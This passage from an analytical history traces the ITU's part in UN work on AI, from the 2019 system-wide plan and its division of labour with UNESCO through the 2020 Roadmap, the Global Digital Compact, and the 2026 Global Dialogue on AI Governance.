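- **Policy, law and human rights:** oversight of automated decisions, protection against discrimination, and human control over decisions that affect work.

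It then sorts nine commitments by how well AI's effects were understood. Where certainty was high, agencies were to act at once on internet access and national AI strategies, on education and retraining, and on the UN's own expertise. Where knowledge was still developing, they were to gather evidence while bringing more people from developing countries into the discussion, exchanging experience and improving data. Where uncertainty was high, they were to allow innovation within limits, with commitments on local start-ups, regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let companies test products under a regulator's supervision), and ethical and human rights safeguards.

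Sorting by certainty was a good way to plan for a technology that few people understood. But it put human rights safeguards in the cluster agencies knew least about, which a hurried agency could read as permission to postpone them. The drafters more likely meant that the right safeguards were still unclear.

The plan was not binding and listed measures that the UN system "may consider pursuing". The International Monetary Fund still opted out of endorsing them, citing the scope of its mandate and its specific legal status. By 2021 the Fund was nevertheless contributing descriptions of its AI projects to the compilation, according to the ITU.

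### What came of the plan

The Board left the workplan, the measures of progress and the choice of lead agencies for later, with the ITU as "institutional focal point". The ITU later analysed gaps in the UN's AI work, but the summaries of the 2021, 2022 and 2023 compilations mention the plan without measuring progress against its nine commitments. The plan's effect is therefore hard to establish, even where something it called for happened.

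The plan's clearest match is its measure to review existing UN instruments and find where they might not keep pace with AI. The 2024 white paper on AI governance did much of this, and the Board endorsed it that May, according to the ITU. Another measure called for yearly published surveys of AI knowledge and capacity across the UN. The compilation comes close to this, but it lists projects and includes little about what the staff know, and it began before the plan.

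Internet access has improved since 2019, when the plan reported that 50% of the world was offline. Bogdan-Martin put the share at a third in her foreword to the 2023 edition. Most of the credit probably belongs to the companies and governments that built the networks, with little due to the UN plan.

The plan also called for AI training for UN staff. *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment Across the UN* (2025) announced an "AI Academy" for this purpose, run by UNICC, the UN's shared computing centre. The announcement came six years after the plan and may have been unrelated to it. The UN's High-level Committee on Management had set up its own AI task force, which produced the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024). The ITU also opened an "AI Hub" for its own staff. By the end of 2025 the UN system had at least three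 things called an AI hub: the computing centre's, the ITU's and the new database. They do different jobs, but the shared name might suggest to an outsider that nobody had coordinated the naming.

In the ITU's 2019 compilation, the FAO endorsed the four layers but warned that concentrating on a single technology "could be an error". It also suggested AI training for the people who would write the UN's AI strategy. Its comments refer to seven principles, probably those of an earlier draft. The 2020 edition reprinted the comments, although the Board's plan had ten principles by then.

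### Dividing the work with UNESCO

The ITU and UNESCO were used to working together. In 2010 they had set up the Broadband Commission, a group of business leaders, officials and others that promotes internet access. Their heads served as its vice-chairs. Broadband suited both agencies because the ITU dealt with networks and UNESCO was interested in what schools could do with them.

On AI, the ITU and UNESCO were closer to being rivals. The ITU introduced the 2018 compilation by calling AI for Good the leading UN platform for dialogue on AI. UNESCO's entry, some twenty pages later, has a heading about "positioning UNESCO as a platform for international intellectual debate on AI". UNESCO was also planning training and policy advice for governments, much as the ITU was.

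In the inter-agency working group that UNESCO and the ITU have led since 2020, UNESCO took on the ethics of AI and the ITU took on capacity development and the analysis of gaps, according to the ITU. This division followed the work each agency was already doing, which is probably the easiest basis to agree on, though it may not be the best.

Zhao seems to have been content with it. In his 2020 foreword, he echoed other agencies' calls for ethical frameworks without claiming the job for the ITU. His last foreword, which he also published as the article *UN activities on AI report to launch at WTPF-21* (Zhao, 2021), described the ITU as co-leading the working group "to coordinate the UN system's expertise on AI". This claims a coordinating role more plainly than anything in his 2018 and 2019 speeches, though it was a role the ITU shared.

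By then UNESCO had achieved the "possible goal" in its 2018 entry. Its member states had adopted the Recommendation on AI ethics a few weeks before Zhao's last edition came out in December 2021. The Recommendation committed governments to more than any summit or compilation had, though it is not a treaty. UNESCO produced it through its own mandate and its members' negotiations, and the ITU's list and plan appear to have contributed little. The ITU helped mainly by leaving the subject to UNESCO, since two competing UN texts on AI ethics would have let governments pick whichever they found more convenient.

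According to the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's technology office, through the working group, then drew on the Recommendation to write principles for the UN's own use of AI, which the Chief Executives Board endorsed in 2022. A text that governments had negotiated at UNESCO now guided other UN agencies, including, at least formally, a refugee agency that screened job candidates with AI. The group has since had some support from governments. A resolution of the ITU's standards assembly and a decision by UNESCO's member states both recognize its work (ITU, 2025).

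### Health as a second model

The ITU's cooperation with the World Health Organization (WHO) on AI was much narrower. Participants in the May 2018 summit saw a need for a common platform on AI in health, and in July the ITU set up a Focus Group on AI for Health with the WHO, open to anyone interested. According to the ITU, the group had two years to work towards standard benchmarks, so that evaluators could test programs, such as one for recognizing skin disease, on common data and by a common method. The WHO could supply medical authority and the ITU a procedure for writing standards, so they did not duplicate each other's work.

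This is probably the best early example of a summit leading to work with a definite purpose, and it took only two months. The ITU was less careful about the likely benefits. It wrote that such programs could be on six billion smartphones by 2021, but that figure doesn't measure whether patients would be better off. The work continued well beyond the original two years, and in 2025 the ITU was still promoting standardized guidelines through a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health.

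## The digital cooperation panel, the 2020 Roadmap and what followed

While the ITU was collecting reports from other agencies, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was looking for a broader way to address scattered work on technology. In July 2018 he convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation and asked it how governments, companies, researchers and civil society could work together better. Its 20 members, none of them from the ITU, served in a personal capacity. Melinda Gates of the Gates Foundation and Jack Ma of the Chinese company Alibaba were co-chairs, and the other members included Vinton Cerf of Google, the economist Jean Tirole and several current or former ministers.

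The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019, about two weeks after Zhao opened the third AI for Good summit. Its recommendation on AI mostly concerned how people should build and use the technology. The Panel said designers should make it possible to explain an AI system's decisions and to hold humans accountable for its use. It also called for audits and certification schemes to check whether systems meet engineering and ethical standards, and said people should never delegate life-and-death decisions to machines.

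Zhao had listed autonomous weapons and biased algorithms among the challenges of AI, but the Panel took a position on both. It wanted governments, companies and others to write standards together, but it did not name a body to host that work or run audits. A body that can only convene could host the work on standards but could not make a company submit to an audit.

### Three designs for cooperation

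The Panel's members could not agree on a single structure for international cooperation, so they described three and left Guterres to consult on them.

The most familiar of these was "Internet Governance Forum Plus". The Internet Governance Forum is an annual UN meeting open to anyone interested in internet policy, and a common complaint is that little comes of its discussions. The Panel proposed adding a "policy incubator", which would look for gaps in regulation and draft proposals for bodies with the power to act on them, and a help desk for governments and others that needed advice. The secretariat would have links to the UN Secretary-General's office. Under this design, the ITU would be one of many organizations that might receive a proposal or a request for help, and the main discussion would happen outside the ITU.

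Under the "distributed co-governance architecture", people concerned with an issue would form a network and write voluntary norms, which governments could turn into law. Permanent platforms would support these networks, and a "network of networks" would coordinate them loosely, with no main forum for discussion. The Panel took the idea from the organizations that run the technical side of the internet, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of its protocols. Almost anyone could have set up or supported a network on AI, including the ITU.

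The "digital commons architecture" would have suited the ITU best. It drew on treaties that treat the sea and outer space as resources for countries to look after jointly. Each track of work would have a lead organization, which could be a UN agency. Participants would meet once a year to compare results and issue guidance, supported by a small UN secretariat. The Panel suggested AI in health and agriculture as possible early topics. The ITU was already working on AI in health with the WHO, and the supporters of Zhao's summit were planning an "AI Commons", so the ITU could have led a track without changing much.

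In all three designs the UN would convene and coordinate lightly, and none of the new bodies could make binding rules. The Panel therefore broadly shared Zhao's view of what the UN should do about technology, but gave less support to his view that the ITU should do it. Its members thought that existing bodies already managed the technical "nuts and bolts" fairly well, and that cooperation was needed more on economic, social and ethical problems. The ITU's expertise is mostly technical. The Panel also complained that some UN agencies, which it did not name, had tried to expand their mandates, "causing overlaps and friction".

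Guterres had instructed the Panel to respect existing UN structures, so it was unlikely to propose taking work away from the ITU. Some participants in its discussions thought that strengthening existing agencies would solve many of the problems. When the Panel listed examples of the UN's value as a convener, it put the ITU's AI summit first, under a slightly incorrect name.

### What the ITU asked for

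The public record of the ITU's input is thin. IISD (2019), a news service on sustainable development, reported that the Panel met the heads of the ITU and two other UN bodies in Geneva in January 2019 to discuss their experience of international cooperation. It did not report what Zhao said. The Panel later thanked the ITU as one of about 70 partners that helped with its consultations.

*How we can foster digital cooperation in the 'age of interdependence'*, the ITU's response to the report, is written in the first person, probably by Zhao. He commended the Panel for recognizing the UN's "unique role" in convening, and added that the ITU had decades of experience in bringing people together. He mentioned AI only once, when he cited the summit (using the Panel's incorrect name for it) as an example of the ITU's convening power. He wrote much more about connectivity. He welcomed the Panel's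 goal of affordable internet access for every adult by 2030, called for trusted measurements of progress, and described closing the digital divide as a core part of the ITU's mandate.

The ITU does not seem to have pressed for more in the consultations that followed. The Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General’s High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019) lists several governments, Microsoft and the Internet Society as having sent written responses to the forum's call for views on the Panel's proposals, but not the ITU. The consultation focused on the forum's own future, in which the ITU had little to gain.

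The ITU's member states discussed the report in a Council working group in September 2019. Johnson, Zhao's deputy, went through the recommendations the ITU could contribute to and said that agencies should bring their specific competencies, pool resources and avoid duplication. ITU's *Report on the outcomes of the CWG-WSIS&SDG activities since Council-19* (2020) says the members wanted the union to stay involved and keep up with the consultations. It records no request about AI. The same group heard an oral update on the UN's plans in January 2021, but ITU's *Report on the outcomes of the CWG-WSIS&SDG activities since Council-20* (2021) gives no details of it.

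Zhao had good reason to ask for little in public, because member states had failed to agree on an AI resolution in Dubai only months before the Panel reported. He may have asked for more in private.

### Who led the follow-up

Guterres's special adviser, Fabrizio Hochschild, organized the follow-up through eight online discussion groups. Each had a few "champions" to lead it and a longer list of other participants. The UN chose the champions for their experience and earlier engagement with the Panel, and to balance regions and types of organization.

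The ITU was a champion of two groups, leading the one on global connectivity with Uganda and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, and the one on digital help desks with UNDP. The champions of the AI group were Finland, France, UNESCO, UN Global Pulse, Hochschild's own office and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The ITU was among the group's more than 40 other participants, as were OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft.

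This weakened the claim that the ITU was at the forefront of the UN's work on AI. By then the ITU had run three AI summits and was coordinating a UN-wide plan on AI for developing countries, so it did not lack experience. The choice may simply reflect a wish to spread the work around, since the ITU took part in seven of the eight groups and already led two. It also fits the division of labour that the ITU and UNESCO agreed on later that year.

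### AI in the Roadmap

Guterres published his plan for acting on the Panel's recommendations, the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) (UN document A/74/821), on 11 June 2020. He saw a gap in international coordination, collaboration and governance on AI, and divided it into three problems:

- **Representation:** developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums on AI, or poorly represented in them.
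- **Coordination:** there were over 160 sets of principles on AI ethics and governance, but no common platform to bring them together.
- **Capacity:** public authorities needed more expertise to oversee AI and to use it for development.

Guterres mentioned AI for Good only when discussing capacity. He wrote that the summit was "aimed at filling this gap", but that without a broader and more systematic effort the world was missing opportunities to use AI for the public good. This is polite but fairly critical. Zhao had presented the summit as a platform for international dialogue, which would also make it at least a partial answer to the problems of representation and coordination. Guterres instead gave UNESCO's work on AI ethics as his example of how the UN could include more countries.

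Guterres's remedy was a new advisory body on AI, with members from governments, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society. It would advise him and the international community, and could also be a forum for sharing good practice and exchanging views on standards. He added that it would take existing mandates and institutions into account, which would have reassured the ITU somewhat. He also planned to appoint a technology envoy as the "first port of call" for anyone approaching the UN on digital matters.

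| What Zhao or the ITU had sought | What Guterres planned |
|---|---|
| The UN as convener on AI | The UN as a platform for policy dialogue, with a technology envoy to facilitate it |
| Governments, companies and researchers in one discussion | An advisory body that included all of them |
| A voice for poorer countries | The same aim, with UNESCO's work as the example |
| The ITU at the forefront on AI | No leading role for the ITU; AI for Good useful but insufficient |
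| AI and data as "a shared resource" | Support for open data and open AI models, mainly through a separate alliance |
| Affordable internet access for all by 2030 | The same goal, with a search for new funding and support for an ITU–UNICEF scheme to connect schools |
| Help for countries that lack digital skills | A joint facility led by the ITU and UNDP |

The UN shared Zhao's view that it should convene discussions on AI, possibly because he had persuaded it, but Guterres intended to do much of the convening from his own office. Guterres also repeated his call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

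The ITU showed no sign of disappointment in a statement the day after the launch, apparently also by Zhao. It welcomed the Roadmap as a "significant milestone" and promised work on connectivity, affordability and training, but did not mention AI. By April 2022 the ITU had kept part of this promise by publishing, with the technology envoy's office, a baseline and targets for universal connectivity. It later cited them in its submission to the UN's next round of negotiations on digital policy.

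### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

Guterres took more than three years to form the advisory body. He appointed its 39 members in October 2023, ten months after Zhao left office. By then ChatGPT had made AI a much more urgent subject for governments. The members served in a personal capacity, as the Panel's had. The Roadmap had promised places for UN entities, which could have given the ITU a seat, but the ITU instead had to contribute from outside, mainly through the inter-agency working group it led with UNESCO.

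In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and an exchange for organizations that write AI standards. The standards exchange was an obvious opportunity for the ITU. The report also proposed an AI office in the UN Secretariat, which was more of a threat because it could have taken over some of the coordination that the ITU and UNESCO were doing. Creating any of these required a decision by governments.

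Governments made part of that decision in September 2024, when the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. It committed them to setting up a scientific panel and starting a global dialogue on AI governance, but left the details for later. The Compact is not a treaty, and it creates no regulator. For the ITU, it mostly meant more of the work it already did. By January 2025, ITU's *Action plan for implementing the Global Digital Compact* (2025) had set out the activities already under way in support of the agreement.

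In August 2025, the ITU reported that it had worked with UNESCO, UNDP and others on a toolkit to help governments use AI safely, according to CADE's *ITU outlines progress on Global Digital Compact implementation*. It had also helped a UN working group map how the agencies would divide the work, with common milestones and ways to monitor progress. The 2019 plan on AI for developing countries had neither, so the milestones were an improvement, at least on paper.

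### The Global Dialogue

The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025, when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN Secretary-General proposes the scientific panel's 40 experts, and the Assembly appoints them. They assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects but do not tell governments how to respond. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss AI governance, but it cannot make binding rules. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI, so they do not cover the autonomous weapons on Zhao's list of risks.

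The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside that year's AI for Good summit. In *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) told the opening ceremony that the Assembly had decided to hold the Dialogue, that two co-chairs led it, and that the ITU and UNESCO coordinated the joint secretariat. In *Together for AI for Good*, her speech to the summit the next day, Bogdan-Martin (2026) said that leaders from more than 160 countries took part and that the scientific panel presented its initial evidence.

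The Dialogue is the closest the UN has come to what Zhao had proposed. Governments, companies and researchers met under the UN's auspices in the ITU's home city, next to the ITU's own summit. Bogdan-Martin repeated Zhao's main argument almost word for word, saying that "no single stakeholder can shape the future of AI alone". But the ITU shared the coordination with UNESCO, and its authority to coordinate came from the General Assembly. The Dialogue has a firmer basis than Zhao's summits did because governments had asked for it.

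At the opening of the Dialogue, Bogdan-Martin spoke proudly of the UN's speed. She said governments did not hold a world summit on the internet until about a decade after it began to reach homes, whereas the Dialogue came three years after generative AI went mainstream. The comparison is a little generous to the UN, because Guterres had identified the lack of a common platform on AI in June 2020, six years before the Dialogue opened, and Zhao had been offering one since 2017.

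The United States objects to the whole effort. Kratsios, the White House adviser, complained in New Delhi about centralized control, but neither of the new bodies can order a government or company to do anything, which answers much of his complaint. Bogdan-Martin gave a more general answer in July, without mentioning the United States. Quoting Pope Leo XIV, she said that people with ideological and practical differences could still talk and reach "a set of basic agreements".

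Neither answer fully meets the objection. Discussions without legal force can still influence what governments regard as normal, and some governments will probably copy ideas from them into national law, which American companies would then have to follow abroad. A government that wants to avoid this has a reason to oppose even a forum limited to discussion. The opposing view is that most countries have no other place to discuss AI with the states that lead in it, and would have to live with the consequences of American and Chinese decisions either way. That seems the stronger argument for holding the Dialogue, but it gives the US government little reason to change its position.

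### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked for more than dialogue. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) that he wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within twelve months, backed by independent oversight. It is hard to see how such oversight could work without agreed rules to check companies or governments against. Zhao never publicly proposed anything of the kind.

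Guterres can only ask governments to agree to a framework. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all of the persuading. The next Dialogue, planned for New York in 2027, is a natural place to discuss a draft, though it has no power to adopt one.

The ITU's part in such a framework would probably be technical. The United States had tried a month earlier to bar the union from supporting work on AI governance at all. Any attempt to lead on the subject would revive that dispute, so working on standards is less risky. In July Bogdan-Martin described ITU work on trusted identities for AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf, for example by buying things. These identities could help an overseer find out which agent did something and for whom. Governments would still have to decide what the agents may do.
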